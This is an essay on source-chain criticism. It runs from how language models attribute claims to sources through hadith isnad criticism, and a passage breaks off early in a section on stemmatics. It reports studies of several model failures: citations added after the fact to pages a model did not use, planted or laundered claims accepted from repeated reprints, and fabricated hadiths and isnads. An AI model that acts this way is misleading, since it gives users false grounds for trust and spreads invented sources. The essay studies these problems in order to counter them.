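# Source-chain criticism and how language models track where claims come from

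## What it means to track where a claim comes from

Source-chain criticism means judging a claim by how it reached the reader. The critic asks who first reported it, who repeated it, what each of them changed or left out, and whether several reports that agree all go back to one person. Historians, scholars of the sayings of the Prophet Muhammad and editors of old manuscripts developed methods for this long before computers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now pass on enormous numbers of claims, often with a link attached. Researchers have started to ask whether models can weigh a claim by its history, and whether people can trace where a model's claims came from.

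In an invented example, a storm hits the town of Aldmouth and its swing bridge jams open. The bridge keeper, who has a clock in the control cabin, tells a reporter from the town paper that the bridge stayed open for three hours. The reporter prints this and names the keeper. A regional news site reprints the article without its last two paragraphs, which included the keeper's name. A web scraper, a program that downloads pages in bulk, saves the text of the reprint but discards the date and byline. A year later, somebody asks a language model about the storm, and the answer includes the sentence "The Aldmouth bridge stayed open for three hours."

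That sentence is the claim, a single statement that can be true or false. The keeper is its origin, the first source in the chain. In other cases the origin is a measurement or an author's own text. The reporter, the regional site, the scraper and the model are transmitters, because each passed the claim on. The chain is the ordered series from keeper to answer. Provenance covers where the claim began and every step by which it reached the reader, though usage varies. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reserve "provenance" for the origin and call the later changes "lineage", and they note that people often confuse the two.

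The reporter got a first-hand report from the keeper, who personally established how long the bridge stayed open. Readers of the newspaper, and everyone after them, have a relayed report, which passed through at least one transmitter who did not establish the fact. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) call the two "testimony" and "hearsay". The wording alone often doesn't show which kind a report is. "The keeper told me" could describe a keeper who watched the clock or one who heard the figure from a colleague on the earlier shift.

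Suppose forty sites carry the reprint. If the keeper made a mistake, all forty contain it. Reports are independent when their errors have no shared cause, and a further report corroborates earlier ones only if it is at least partly independent of them. A ship's log with the time the bridge closed would corroborate the keeper's report, but another reprint would not.

Copying on this scale is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) ran a near-duplicate detector over 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a close copy at another outlet. Some links were false matches on shared boilerplate such as login pages, but removing the boilerplate left the share at 18.9%. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and missed many articles' copies.

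### Four questions about one citation

If the model's answer links to the regional site, a careful reader might ask four questions, and it is easy to mistake the answer to one for the answer to another.

1. Is the claim true?
2. Does the cited page support it?
3. Did the model use that page to produce it?
4. How reliably did the claim reach that page?

In Aldmouth, the answers could be as follows. The claim is false, because the bridge's electronic log shows two hours and the keeper misread the clock. The page supports the claim, since it gives the figure as three hours. The model did not use the page; it had learned the figure in training and would have written "three hours" whatever page it was given. The claim was passed on accurately, since the reporter noted the keeper's figure correctly and the regional site copied it unchanged. If instead the log had shown three hours and the regional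 site had taken its figure from an anonymous comment, the claim would be true but its chain of sources would be nearly worthless.

Researchers have a fairly settled test for the second question, citation support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) counts a statement *s* as attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". The reader may need to do a little reasoning. For example, a paragraph with George Harrison's birth date (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968) supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the truth of the claim and the quality of the source to other measures, so everything a model draws from a source can pass the test even if the source is fabricated.

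The third question is called citation faithfulness. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for it: the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" because it learned the answer in training, then find a document that agrees and cite it. Its output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way.

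Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a narrower test in *Cited but Unused*. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again, reasoning that a model that repeats the original fact must have it from training. Across six small open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify. The four larger models attached citations to such claims about as often as to claims taken from the passages. How often a model repeated the original fact also depended on the set-up. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. Neither study gives a rate to expect from today's large commercial models, but both show that a passage can support a claim even when the model did not use that passage to produce it.

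The difference matters if the page changes. If the regional site corrects its article to two hours, a model that relies on the page will give the new figure, while a model that relies on its training will keep writing "three hours" and link to a page that contradicts it. Until then, the difference may not matter to a reader who opens the page and finds the claim there.

This work gives the fourth question much less attention. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that research on linking claims to sources usually takes each source as given. In the bridge example, that would mean starting from the regional site and never asking about the keeper.

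### Three routes into an answer

How much of this anyone can reconstruct depends on how the claim got into the answer.

The claim may have come from knowledge in the weights, which is what the model learned in training and can state without a document in front of it. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that make up the model. Training adjusts them in small steps to make the model better at predicting text. The scraper's copy of the Aldmouth article would be one document among a vast number, and nothing marks which adjustments came from it. Hohensinner and colleagues note that the weights do not link back to the training data by default. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they learned.

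Any surviving record is therefore outside the model, in the developer's account of its training data, and most such accounts give little detail. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The mean score was 8.9, and only three releases gave a sufficient breakdown of their data by domain. In 24 comparisons within model families, the newer release scored lower than the older one 11 times and higher six times. For example, Meta's report on the first Llama model listed named sources and the share of each, but the later Llama reports have no equivalent. All 41 releases were models with public weights, so the sample leaves out closed commercial models, whose makers presumably disclose no more.

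Retrieval leaves a much better record. A retrieval system fetches documents, for example through a web search, and places them in the model's input before the model answers. The system can log the query, the documents and the exact text it added to the input. Hohensinner and colleagues also treat the answer as naturally attributable to those documents, simply because the system supplied them. The experiments on citation faithfulness count against that inference, because a log of the model's input does not establish what the model used.

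Wang and colleagues grade such links by whether the software running the model records them directly, a person or another model infers them afterwards, or the model itself declares them. They rank declared links, which include any citation the model writes, as the weakest kind. Even a perfect retrieval log would cover only the last part of the chain, from the regional site to the model.

Finally, a claim can reach a model in a message from another model. Developers increasingly split work among several agents, which are models that carry out tasks in steps and use tools. One agent might search, another summarise, and a third write the report. The log can show who sent each message and when, but the message includes the claim's source only if the sender wrote it in.

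Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, took claims that the available evidence could not settle and passed each one through five small open models in turn. They asked every model for a short "verified" summary and supplied no new evidence. When the models passed on only text, 31% of the claims kept their original meaning after the fifth step. When each model received and returned a structured record of the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history, the figure was 96%.

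The gap is very large, but its cause is unclear. The structured record gave each model a separate field for the claim, which may encourage models to copy the claim regardless of what the other fields contain, and Cao and Dou did not test each part of the record separately. Keeping a claim unchanged also does not make it more accurate.

One sentence can mix these routes. One agent might write "three hours" from its weights and send it to a second agent, which then searches the web for a page to link. A reader who sees only the finished report would assume the figure came from that page.

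### Why developers and overseers want provenance

People increasingly ask models for answers that they cannot check themselves. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that browsed the web and collected references for its answers, was partly a response to this problem. *WebGPT* (2021) explains that human raters find it much easier to judge whether a set of sources supports a claim than whether the claim is true, and that they agree with one another more often. It also warns that if raters reward convincing references, the model has an incentive to cherry-pick them, even when the wider evidence contradicts its answer.

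Better models may not remove the need to track where claims come from. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that users need provenance even when the answer is correct, because someone who builds on a synthesis of dozens of papers has to know which paper supports which conclusion. Critics reply that constant checking takes time and computing power, and that automating the work is hardly worthwhile if checking takes as long as writing the answer. That objection is reasonable for casual questions but weaker where one wrong claim would spread into later work, since tracing the damage afterwards also takes time.

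Planted claims are a second worry. Soon after Google added AI summaries to its search results in 2024, some users got advice to put glue on pizza, apparently taken from joke posts on Reddit. Nobody had set out to fool the system, which suggests that a deliberate attempt might take little effort. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models a single document from a plainly unreliable source, such as a fan-fiction site, and told them to disregard untrustworthy sources. Every model repeated the document's claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, although the same models could correctly rank the sources when asked. Those models are now well out of date, so the rates do not describe current models.

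Someone who wants to plant a claim can also pay to have it repeated. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people. Going from one report to three identical reprints raised acceptance from 6% to 71% in Llama 3.2, a very small model, and from 21% to 90% in phi4, a somewhat larger one. This is a form of citation laundering, which means presenting a claim as established because many sources repeat it, when all of them depend on one weak origin. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. This is to be expected, because the content of such claims doesn't show which are true, and the history of the reports is almost the only evidence available.

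The source of a claim also affects how confident an answer should sound. "The bridge stayed open for three hours", "the bridge keeper put it at three hours" and "a regional site gives three hours without naming a source" could all describe the same event, but a reader would rightly act on them differently. A model needs the chain of sources to choose the right wording. In one test by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer True, False or Unsure. It accepted 59% of the false claims when given three copies of a report, but answered Unsure every time when a note said that all the copies were reprints of one wire story. The experimenters supplied that note, whereas a model on the open web would usually have to work out for itself that the copies shared a source.

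### Older traditions and newer research

Three scholarly traditions dealt with versions of these problems first. Muslim scholars developed isnad criticism to judge hadith, which are reports about the Prophet Muhammad. Each hadith comes with an isnad, a list of the people who passed it on. The scholars graded those people for honesty and accuracy, looked for gaps in the list, and examined the report's content separately.

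Stemmatics is the method editors use when only copies of an author's original survive. They look for distinctive mistakes that several copies share, which usually point to a common ancestor, and use them to draw a family tree of the copies.

Historians who work with spoken accounts separate what a speaker witnessed from what the speaker heard from others. They then ask how many tellers a story passed through and what reasons those tellers had to remember it, reshape it or drop it.

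Two lines of technical research both call their subject "attribution", as Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Researchers in one of them, citation generation, build systems that attach sources to a model's statements, and measure whether the sources support the statements. A source can support a statement without having played any part in producing it.

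Training data attribution means estimating which training examples affected a given output, and by how much. It concerns what caused the output, and the examples it picks out sometimes have no visible connection to the claim's content.

Direct attempts to connect the traditions to the technical work are few and recent. Raja's *Grading the Narrators* (2026) grades scrapers and models much as hadith scholars graded narrators, and Raja knew of no earlier systematic adaptation. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a provenance-tracing tool that would score each link in a claim's chain.

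## Judging a report by its named transmitters: isnad criticism

In a classical collection, a hadith opens with its isnad, in a form such as "A told us, from B, from C, who heard the Prophet say". The matn, the content of the report, follows. A reader can therefore see who is supposed to have passed the claim on at every step, which the person asking about the Aldmouth bridge could not.

Muhammad ibn Sirin, a scholar who died in 729, recalled that at first nobody asked for a hadith's isnad, and that the demand for names began with a civil war, most probably the one of 680–692. *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism* (Brown, 2021) describes how the supporters of two rival leaders, 'Ali and Mu'awiya, had already forged sayings of the Prophet to use against each other. Some later forgers meant well. Ghulam Khalil, a holy man so popular in Baghdad that the markets closed on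 the day he died, admitted making up hadiths to soften people's hearts.

Asking for an isnad got rid of claims with no source at all, but a forger could invent the isnad too, so critics needed ways to test it. Their criteria appear in the standard definition of a sound (*sahih*) hadith, which requires a continuous chain in which every transmitter is upright and precise, with no anomaly and no hidden defect. Ibn al-Salah (d. 1245) gives these five conditions in *Introduction to the Science of Hadith*, as does Ibn Hajar (d. 1449) in his short handbook, *Nukhbat al-Fikr*. Brown cautions that the early critics, who worked from the eighth to the tenth century, were less formal than this and closer to investigative reporters, who ask who the source is and whether anybody else confirms the story.

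### Testing each link

A chain is continuous if each transmitter got the report directly from the one before. A transmitter who said "he narrated to me" or "I heard" was claiming direct contact, and critics generally accepted this from anyone who was not a known liar. "From" (*'an*) was ambiguous, so critics would compare the teacher's date of death with the student's age and check whether the two could have been in the same place. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, who compiled one of the two most respected collections, was satisfied if the two lived at the same time and had probably met, while others wanted proof that they had met at least once.

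Some gaps are obvious because the speaker quotes the Prophet but was born too late to have met him. Critics usually rejected these reports, but made exceptions where research supported them. Al-Hasan al-Basri, a famous preacher of Basra, often quoted the Prophet in this way. Yahya al-Qattan went through al-Hasan's incomplete reports and found versions with full chains for all but two. But al-Hasan's contemporary Ibn Sirin thought the reports useless, because al-Hasan was uncritical about sources.

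A gap that the wording hides, which critics called *tadlis*, is harder to spot. Suppose a student steps out of a dictation session, gets the hadiths he missed from a classmate, and later says, "The teacher said...". The teacher may well have said it, but the student has dropped the classmate from the chain, so nobody can check whether the classmate took good notes. According to Brown, very few transmitters were entirely innocent of this.

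Critics worked out whom each transmitter tended to leave out of his chains. Sufyan ibn 'Uyayna omitted only reliable people, so critics trusted him even when he didn't make clear whether he had heard a report directly. Ibn Ishaq, who wrote a famous biography of the Prophet, often omitted weak transmitters, so critics relied on him only when he said he had heard the report directly.

Each transmitter also needed integrity (*'adala*), which covered honesty, belief and conduct, and precision (*dabt*). To measure precision, critics collected everything a person had narrated from each teacher and compared it with what that teacher's other students narrated. They rated him precise if his reports nearly always matched and weak if they rarely did. By the mid-ninth century, critics classed a person as unknown, and his report as unreliable, unless two well-known transmitters had narrated from him.

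This measure of precision is a track record, and it is probably the part of the method that modern readers will find easiest to accept. But it misses a teacher's mistake if all the students wrote it down, because they agree with one another and so all look precise.

Later theorists gave integrity and precision equal weight, but Brown argues that early critics cared much more about precision. Al-Bukhari, the most revered of them, accepted two hadiths through 'Imran ibn Hittan, who belonged to an extreme sect that Sunnis considered heretical. Critics also kept the hadiths of Isma'il ibn 'Ulayya, who once got so drunk that he had to go home on a donkey. But they rejected transmitters who lied about hadith. They excluded al-Shadhakuni, who had perhaps the best memory of his time, because he altered hadiths to suit the occasion.

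### Grades and the dictionaries behind them

Critics recorded their ratings in biographical dictionaries. One of the largest, by al-Mizzi, covers the transmitters in the six main Sunni collections and fills 35 volumes in its modern edition. Ibn Abi Hatim al-Razi (d. 938) set out eight grades, defined by what a scholar could do with a person's reports. Reports from a "reliable" transmitter could serve as legal proof on their own, and those from a "sincere" one could do so if other reports supported them. Reports from transmitters in the next five grades, ending with "weak", could only support other reports. Reports from a "liar" could not be used even as support.

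Critics often disagreed about the same transmitter. Criticism usually outweighed approval if the critic gave a reason, but scholars also considered the critic's own biases. They discounted Malik ibn Anas's attacks on Ibn Ishaq because the two men had a feud. Al-Juzajani detested Shiites, so when he called somebody a heretical Shiite, later scholars assumed he was exaggerating. When he approved of somebody, they took it as good evidence that the person had no Shiite leanings.

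The Companions were the people who had seen the Prophet as believers and died as Muslims. By about 900, Sunni scholars treated every one of them as upright, partly as a matter of doctrine and partly because the earliest critics had lived too late to test the Companions' accuracy. The step nearest the Prophet therefore rests on a general assumption, while critics examined the later transmitters one by one.

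Critics graded a hadith by the grades of the people who transmitted it and by whether other reports corroborated it. Fair (*hasan*) ranked below sound. Al-Tirmidhi (d. 892) explained the term in a closing chapter of his collection, which the annotated translation *Tirmidhi's Kitab al-Ilal* (2025) calls the first book known to define such terms. A fair hadith has nobody in its chain whom critics accused of lying, is not anomalous, and comes through more than one chain. Weak (*da'if*) hadiths ranged from slightly flawed to nearly worthless, and forged (*mawdu'*) ones ranked lowest.

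Sound and fair hadiths both counted as proof in law. Critics were stricter when more was at stake. Ibn Hanbal, who founded one of the Sunni schools of law, said he was strict about chains when a hadith made something lawful or forbidden, and lax when it only praised a good deed.

### Looking for other chains

A hadith could have an apparently perfect chain and still be wrong, because good transmitters make mistakes. To find these hidden defects (*'ilal*), critics gathered every version of a report and compared them. Al-Daraqutni (d. 995) did this with a hadith in Muslim's collection about believers seeing God on the Day of Judgment. He concluded that the words belonged to Ibn Abi Layla, a scholar of the generation after the Companions, and that somebody had wrongly attributed them to the Prophet. In cases like this, the chain that looked most impressive was the mistaken one. When versions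 conflicted, critics gave more weight to the more reliable transmitters rather than just counting how many supported each version.

Ibn Hibban (d. 965) explained how to search for corroboration, using a report that Hammad ibn Salama narrated from Ayyub, from Ibn Sirin, from the Companion Abu Hurayra, from the Prophet. Suppose nobody else narrates it from Ayyub. The critic should then ask:

1. Did several of Hammad's students narrate it from Hammad? If so, Hammad really did pass it on.
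2. Did anyone reliable besides Ayyub narrate it from Ibn Sirin?
3. Did anyone reliable besides Ibn Sirin narrate it from Abu Hurayra?
4. Did anyone besides Abu Hurayra narrate it from the Prophet?

A yes to any of the last three questions gives the report some basis. If the answer to every question about Hammad's sources is no, and the report contradicts what the others passed on, Ibn Hibban concludes that the lone narrator forged it.

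This procedure is useful because it separates the different things a second report might confirm. A report from another student of Ayyub would confirm only that Ayyub said it, and is called a *mutaba'a*, or parallel. A similar report through another Companion would support the claim that the Prophet said it, and critics called this a *shahid*. In both cases, the second report corroborates only the transmission from the point where the chains separate, and how much it should raise a reader's confidence has to be calculated.

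The strongest reports were mass-transmitted (*mutawatir*), meaning that so many people passed them on that they could not have invented them together. Scholars proposed minimums from four to seventy people, and a report had to meet the minimum at every stage of transmission. They considered such reports certain and all others only probable. Ibn al-Salah thought that at most one hadith qualified, the Prophet's warning that anyone who deliberately lied about him would go to hell.

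Later scholars were more lenient. Al-Suyuti (d. 1505) listed 111 hadiths as mass-transmitted because ten or more Companions had narrated each one, although he did not show that as many people transmitted them at later stages, and some of the chains were unreliable. Seven leading early critics called various versions of the hadith "I am the city of knowledge and 'Ali is its gate" baseless, but Ibn Hajar, al-Suyuti and others later took the versions together and graded the hadith fair. Brown notes that scholars upgrading weak hadiths often found their extra versions in books that early critics had written to expose bad transmitters. Versions recorded as examples of error were thus used as evidence, which is close to the citation laundering described in the previous section.

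### Exact words and general meaning

A chain can be sound even if the wording of the report changed along the way. Hadith scholars distinguished transmission of the exact words from transmission by meaning, which conveys the same sense in other words. Most allowed the second if the transmitter knew Arabic well enough to preserve the sense, but this permission did not extend to rewording someone else's written book.

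Critics had to make allowances because transmitters' memories were fallible. Sufyan ibn 'Uyayna used to narrate that the Prophet sought God's protection from four things: unbearable hardship, misfortune, an evil fate and the triumph of enemies. He admitted that the original had only three and that he had added one himself, but he no longer knew which. Transmitters' own comments could also slip into the text, a fault common enough that critics named it *idraj*.

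"The Prophet said these words" and "the Prophet said something to this effect" are therefore separate claims. Two versions with different wording can both support the second claim, and critics did count a differently worded report as corroboration of the idea. But the two versions don't settle which words he used. This may hardly matter to a preacher, but a jurist whose rule depends on one particular word needs the first claim to be true.

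### "Actions are by intentions"

One of the best-known hadiths in Islam shows how these rules work together. In it, the Prophet says that actions depend on intentions, and that someone who emigrates for worldly gain or to marry a woman gets credit only for that. Some versions have "intention" instead of "intentions", which doesn't change the meaning.

Al-Bukhari included it several times. In one place, as Hadith Unlocked's *Forty Ḥadīth of Nawawī* sets out the chain, he had it from Qutayba ibn Sa'id, who had it from 'Abd al-Wahhab. The chain then runs back through Yahya ibn Sa'id al-Ansari, Muhammad ibn Ibrahim and 'Alqama ibn Waqqas to the Companion 'Umar, who became the second caliph. Muslim's collection names more people who narrated it from Yahya, and iHadis' *Sahih Muslim 1907b* gives several of these chains in a single entry. Put together, the transmission looks like this:

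| Stage | Who passed the report on |
|---|---|
| Companion | 'Umar ibn al-Khattab |
| Next | 'Alqama ibn Waqqas |
| Next | Muhammad ibn Ibrahim |
| Next | Yahya ibn Sa'id al-Ansari |
| Next | Malik, Sufyan al-Thawri, al-Layth ibn Sa'd, Hammad ibn Zayd, 'Abd al-Wahhab, Yazid ibn Harun and many others |

In the text of *Jami' al-Tirmidhi* that Parallel Quran reproduces, al-Tirmidhi says he knows the hadith only through Yahya. He grades it highly and names Malik and al-Thawri among those who narrated it from Yahya. Ibn Hajar doubted a claim that seven hundred people had heard it from Yahya, because he had not found even a hundred after years of looking.

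Whichever number is right, the people who claim to have heard the hadith from Yahya can only testify that he told it to them. When dozens of them agree, it becomes practically certain that he did. But none of them was present when Muhammad ibn Ibrahim told Yahya, or when 'Umar spoke to 'Alqama. If Yahya had misremembered, every one of his students would have repeated the mistake, just as forty reprints repeat the bridge keeper's. If the early steps taken together were 80% likely to be accurate, even a thousand students could not raise confidence in the hadith above 80%.

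Sunni critics accepted it anyway, because of who the early transmitters were. islam.wiki's *Commentary on the Forty Hadith of al-Nawawi* describes Muhammad ibn Ibrahim as a trustworthy narrator whose hadiths appear in all six main collections, and assesses Yahya similarly. Critics allowed uncorroborated reports from transmitters whose other reports had been confirmed often enough. *Nukhbat al-Fikr* classifies a hadith with a single line of transmission at its root as "absolutely unique", which does not make it weak. But the case for this hadith depends on the reliability of four people, and the large number of later transmitters does not strengthen it.

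The large number still misled some readers into calling the hadith mass-transmitted. The commentary on islam.wiki rejects this for the reason just given, but allows that the hadith might be "mutawatir in its meaning", since the Qur'an and other hadiths express the same idea. That is a reasonable defence of the idea, but it does little to show whether the Prophet spoke this sentence.

### The chain is also a claim

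The reasoning about Yahya holds only if the names in the chain are genuine. But each link is itself a claim that one person heard something from another, and that claim can be false. Brown thinks that people forged isnads even more often than they forged content.

Al-Daraqutni traced a notebook of hadiths in praise of reason to a forger named Maysara ibn 'Abd Rabbihi. Dawud al-Muhabbir took the hadiths and attached chains of his own. 'Abd al-'Aziz ibn Abi Raja' and then Sulayman ibn 'Isa did the same. A reader would have found four sets of chains leading to four scholars who seemed to agree on sayings that Maysara had made up.

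A false chain can also be attached to a hadith that critics accept. 'Amr ibn 'Ubayd, an eighth-century theologian, wanted to use a well-known hadith in debate but had no chain for it. He claimed to have heard it from his teacher, al-Hasan al-Basri, who had never transmitted it. Critics called 'Amr a liar but still accepted the hadith through other chains. Exposing a false chain removes one reason to believe a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false.

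### When did the chains begin?

Medieval critics thought they could separate forged chains from honest ones. Many modern historians have been less sure, and their argument has centred on the common link, the transmitter shared by several chains for one report. The common link for "actions are by intentions" is Yahya, who died around 760, more than a century after 'Umar.

Joseph Schacht opened the modern debate with *The Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950). He compared legal texts of different dates and found doctrines that earlier texts attributed to jurists and later ones to Companions or the Prophet. He concluded that isnads tended to grow backwards, as people attributed their school's opinions to ever older and higher authorities. On this view, a complete chain to the Prophet could be a sign that a hadith is late. Schacht also argued from silence that if a jurist did not cite a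 hadith that would have won him a dispute, the hadith probably did not exist yet.

The tradition contains some support for Schacht. Brown quotes an early jurist who confessed, "When we arrived at an opinion through reasoning we made it into a hadith". The argument from silence is weaker, because a jurist might not have known a hadith that was circulating in another city. Early scholars such as Malik and Abu Hanifa also quoted the Prophet informally without giving a chain. If later scholars looked up the missing names, their chains would be longer without any fabrication.

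In *Muslim Tradition* (1983) and later studies, G. H. A. Juynboll turned the common link into a tool for dating sayings. He asked why a saying of the Prophet would pass through one person at a time for a century and then reach dozens. He thought the common link had most likely put the saying into circulation and supplied the single line of transmitters behind it. He had more confidence in a common link when several of that person's students had many students of their own, because a later writer would have found it harder to invent the whole pattern. On this reading, the evidence for the saying about intentions would show only what Yahya taught, not what anyone said before him.

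Michael Cook doubted even that. In *Early Muslim Dogma* (1981), he argued that chains could multiply artificially. This can happen through the hidden gaps described above. In an invented case, Khalid hears a report from a classmate, Zayd, who says it came from their teacher, Musa. Khalid would rather cite the teacher, so he leaves Zayd out. Musa now appears to have told two students. If a few more people do the same, Musa looks like a solid common link, even though Zayd may have made the report up.

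Cook later tested common-link dating on prophecies about the end of time. A prophecy that matches events up to a certain year and then goes wrong was probably written around that year, so it can be dated without the isnad. The dates from common links poorly matched the dates from the prophecies' contents. Andreas Görke has since reworked the same cases and defended the method.

Harald Motzki replied to the sceptics by arguing that common links were often the first people to collect and teach hadiths systematically. A teacher who had to name a source would name one, usually the one he thought best, so the single line behind him need not mean that nobody else had known the report. Motzki also studied an early collection by 'Abd al-Razzaq and found that Ibn Jurayj, one of its main sources, cited some teachers far more than others and sometimes admitted doubt. A forger who wanted authority would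 have had little reason to do either.

Motzki's main contribution was isnad-cum-matn analysis, which compares a report's chains with its wording. A researcher collects every surviving version of the report, draws the chains as a tree, groups the texts by shared wording, and checks whether the groups match the branches. If Khalid really heard the report from Musa, his version should differ from Zayd's in small ways, as two students' notes on one lecture do. If Khalid took it from Zayd and changed the chain, Zayd's distinctive phrases should appear in Khalid's text.

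This is a good answer to Cook in cases where many versions survive. A forger could have varied the wording too, but many forgers would have had to do so consistently, in texts that ended up in different collections. The method is much less useful before the common link, where there is only one line of transmission and nothing to compare it with. For the hadith on intentions, it could show that Yahya taught it and roughly in what words, but it could not trace the hadith back to 'Umar. Scholars still discuss the approach, and Little (2024) reports on a two-day conference about it that Georgetown and Charles Sturt universities hosted in January 2024.

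### Did the critics judge content?

Scholars also dispute whether early hadith critics judged a report's content (matn). Western scholars generally held that these critics examined only the chain and would accept an absurd report if its transmitters were reputable. In *How We Know Early Ḥadith Critics Did Matn Criticism* (2008), Brown argued that they did judge content and deliberately hid that they were doing so.

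Brown's examples are fairly convincing. Al-Bukhari rejected a hadith that the signs of the Day of Judgment would come after the year 200 of the Islamic calendar, because that year had passed without them. He criticised a transmitter for a hadith in which the Prophet forbids breaking Muslim coins, because Muslims did not yet mint coins in the Prophet's time. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj dismissed a report that five chapters of the Qur'an each equal a quarter of the book. Brown also found that many hadiths listed in early books about weak transmitters appear again in later books of forgeries, this time with open objections to their content.

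Brown explains the secrecy by the critics' rivalry with the Mu'tazila, rationalist theologians who wanted to judge hadiths by reason and the Qur'an. Admitting that a hadith with a perfect chain could be false because of what it said would have conceded the rationalists' argument. So critics treated a problem in the content as a sign of a fault in the chain, looked for the transmitter to blame, and listed the hadith as evidence against that person. Little's website, Islamic Origins, gives a partly similar account, in which critics openly rejected sectarian content but usually kept quiet when they objected that a report was anachronistic or implausible.

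The question has had consequences outside universities. *Hadith Criticism between Traditionists and Jurisprudents* describes how, in the twentieth century, the question became a stand-in for the argument over whether the Islamic tradition needed sweeping reform.

If Brown is right, narrators' grades partly reflect what critics thought of the hadiths they narrated. A critic who disliked what a hadith said could lower its narrator's grade, which then counted against everything else that person narrated. Anyone who now uses the dictionaries as a neutral record of reliability also adopts the critics' views about what the Prophet could have said.

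### Language models at the same work

Several groups have trained software to tell genuine hadiths from fake ones. *Pretrained Models Against Traditional Machine Learning for Detecting Fake Hadith* (2025) used 8,544 hadiths, 1,536 of them fake. The best model, a small Arabic language model called AraBERT, had an F1 score of 99.94% with the isnads included and 98.23% without them. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of real positives it finds.) Simpler methods lost more without the isnads. A decision tree, for example, fell from 99.59% to 87.89%. The paper concludes that the isnad is crucial for authentication.

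The results may have a simpler explanation. All the genuine hadiths came from al-Bukhari's collection, and all the fakes came from one modern website. The researchers removed the chains from the genuine hadiths only, which suggests that the fakes had few or none. If so, a model could score almost perfectly by checking whether the text begins with a list of names. Even without the chains, it could learn to recognise al-Bukhari's style or the website's formatting. The study did not test forgeries with respectable isnads or sound hadiths from other collections, the cases hadith critics concentrated on. A program that always answered "genuine" would have been right for 82% of the full set.

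The paper also describes an earlier classifier that accounted for the order of the narrators. It labelled hadiths as forged if their narrators were missing from its training data. A hadith critic would have called these narrators unknown and set the report aside, which is a much weaker verdict than calling it forged.

Tests of general chatbots have been less systematic. Kurt (2025), in *The Usability of Artificial Intelligence in Isnad Criticism*, asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to analyse the isnad of one hadith, about giving alms for each joint of the body, and did the same analysis by hand. The chatbots' opinions of the narrators were similar to Kurt's. Kurt warns that the answers depend heavily on the user's prior knowledge and that users should check them against printed or reputable digital sources. A test on one hadith is weak evidence of accuracy in general. The models may also have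 been repeating ratings from the biographical dictionaries, which is useful but is a different skill from working out a rating by comparing transmissions.

Models also produce new forgeries. El Ganadi (2026), in *The Illusion of Knowledge*, reports fabricated hadiths among the errors in a project to build an AI-assisted library of Arabic-script works in Palermo. El Ganadi adds that models working on classical commentary invent isnads, credit opinions to the wrong scholars, and merge competing reports into one story. The merging may do the most damage to this kind of scholarship, because critics need the differences between versions to find defects. The Arabic is fluent and gives readers no sign that the model has made something up.

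By the late twelfth century, scholars treated any hadith that did not already appear in a book as a forgery. Searching the digitised collections would catch many invented hadiths in the same way, but it would catch a real hadith with an invented isnad only if the search also compared the chains.

In *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models*, Haque and Islam (2026) review the wider field and find its benchmarks too easy. Most of the best results come from the six main Sunni collections, which are well edited and regular in layout. In one dataset of 650,000 narrations from 926 books, much of the material does not fit the structure that earlier experiments assumed. Software now separates the isnad from the matn fairly well, but in longer texts even human readers disagree about where one stops and the other starts. Haque and Islam want systems that help scholars find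 variants, commentary and disagreements, and oppose leaving religious rulings to software.

They also conclude that language models have not solved the problem of identifying which person a name refers to. In one study, a model did well on chains the researchers had generated but worse on real ones. Critics must solve this problem first, because they cannot look up a transmitter's grade without knowing who the transmitter is. Even the hadith on intentions has this difficulty. Both Sufyan al-Thawri and Sufyan ibn 'Uyayna narrated it from Yahya, and chains often say only "Sufyan". Critics thought that Ibn 'Uyayna left out only the names of reliable transmitters, while al-Thawri regularly passed on hadiths that others considered unreliable.

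## Reconstructing copies from shared errors: stemmatics

A hadith critic starts with a list of names to check, but an editor of Seneca or of a medieval poem usually has no such list, because scribes rarely recorded which book they were copying. In stemmatics, the editor infers how the copies are related from the mistakes they share.

Editors call each surviving copy of a text a witness. A stemma is a family tree of the witnesses, including any lost copies the editor must assume to explain how the witnesses are related. The archetype, at the top of the tree, is the latest copy from which all the witnesses descend. It is usually lost. It is not the author's original, and scribes may have introduced mistakes between the two. The method is often named after Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century German scholar, but many people contributed to it, and Paul Maas set it out as a system in 1927.

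### Why editors look for mistakes

If ten copies contain the same strange mistake, one scribe probably made it and later scribes copied it. If the copies share a word that the author wrote, each could have inherited it through a separate line of careful scribes, so their agreement isn't evidence of who copied from whom.

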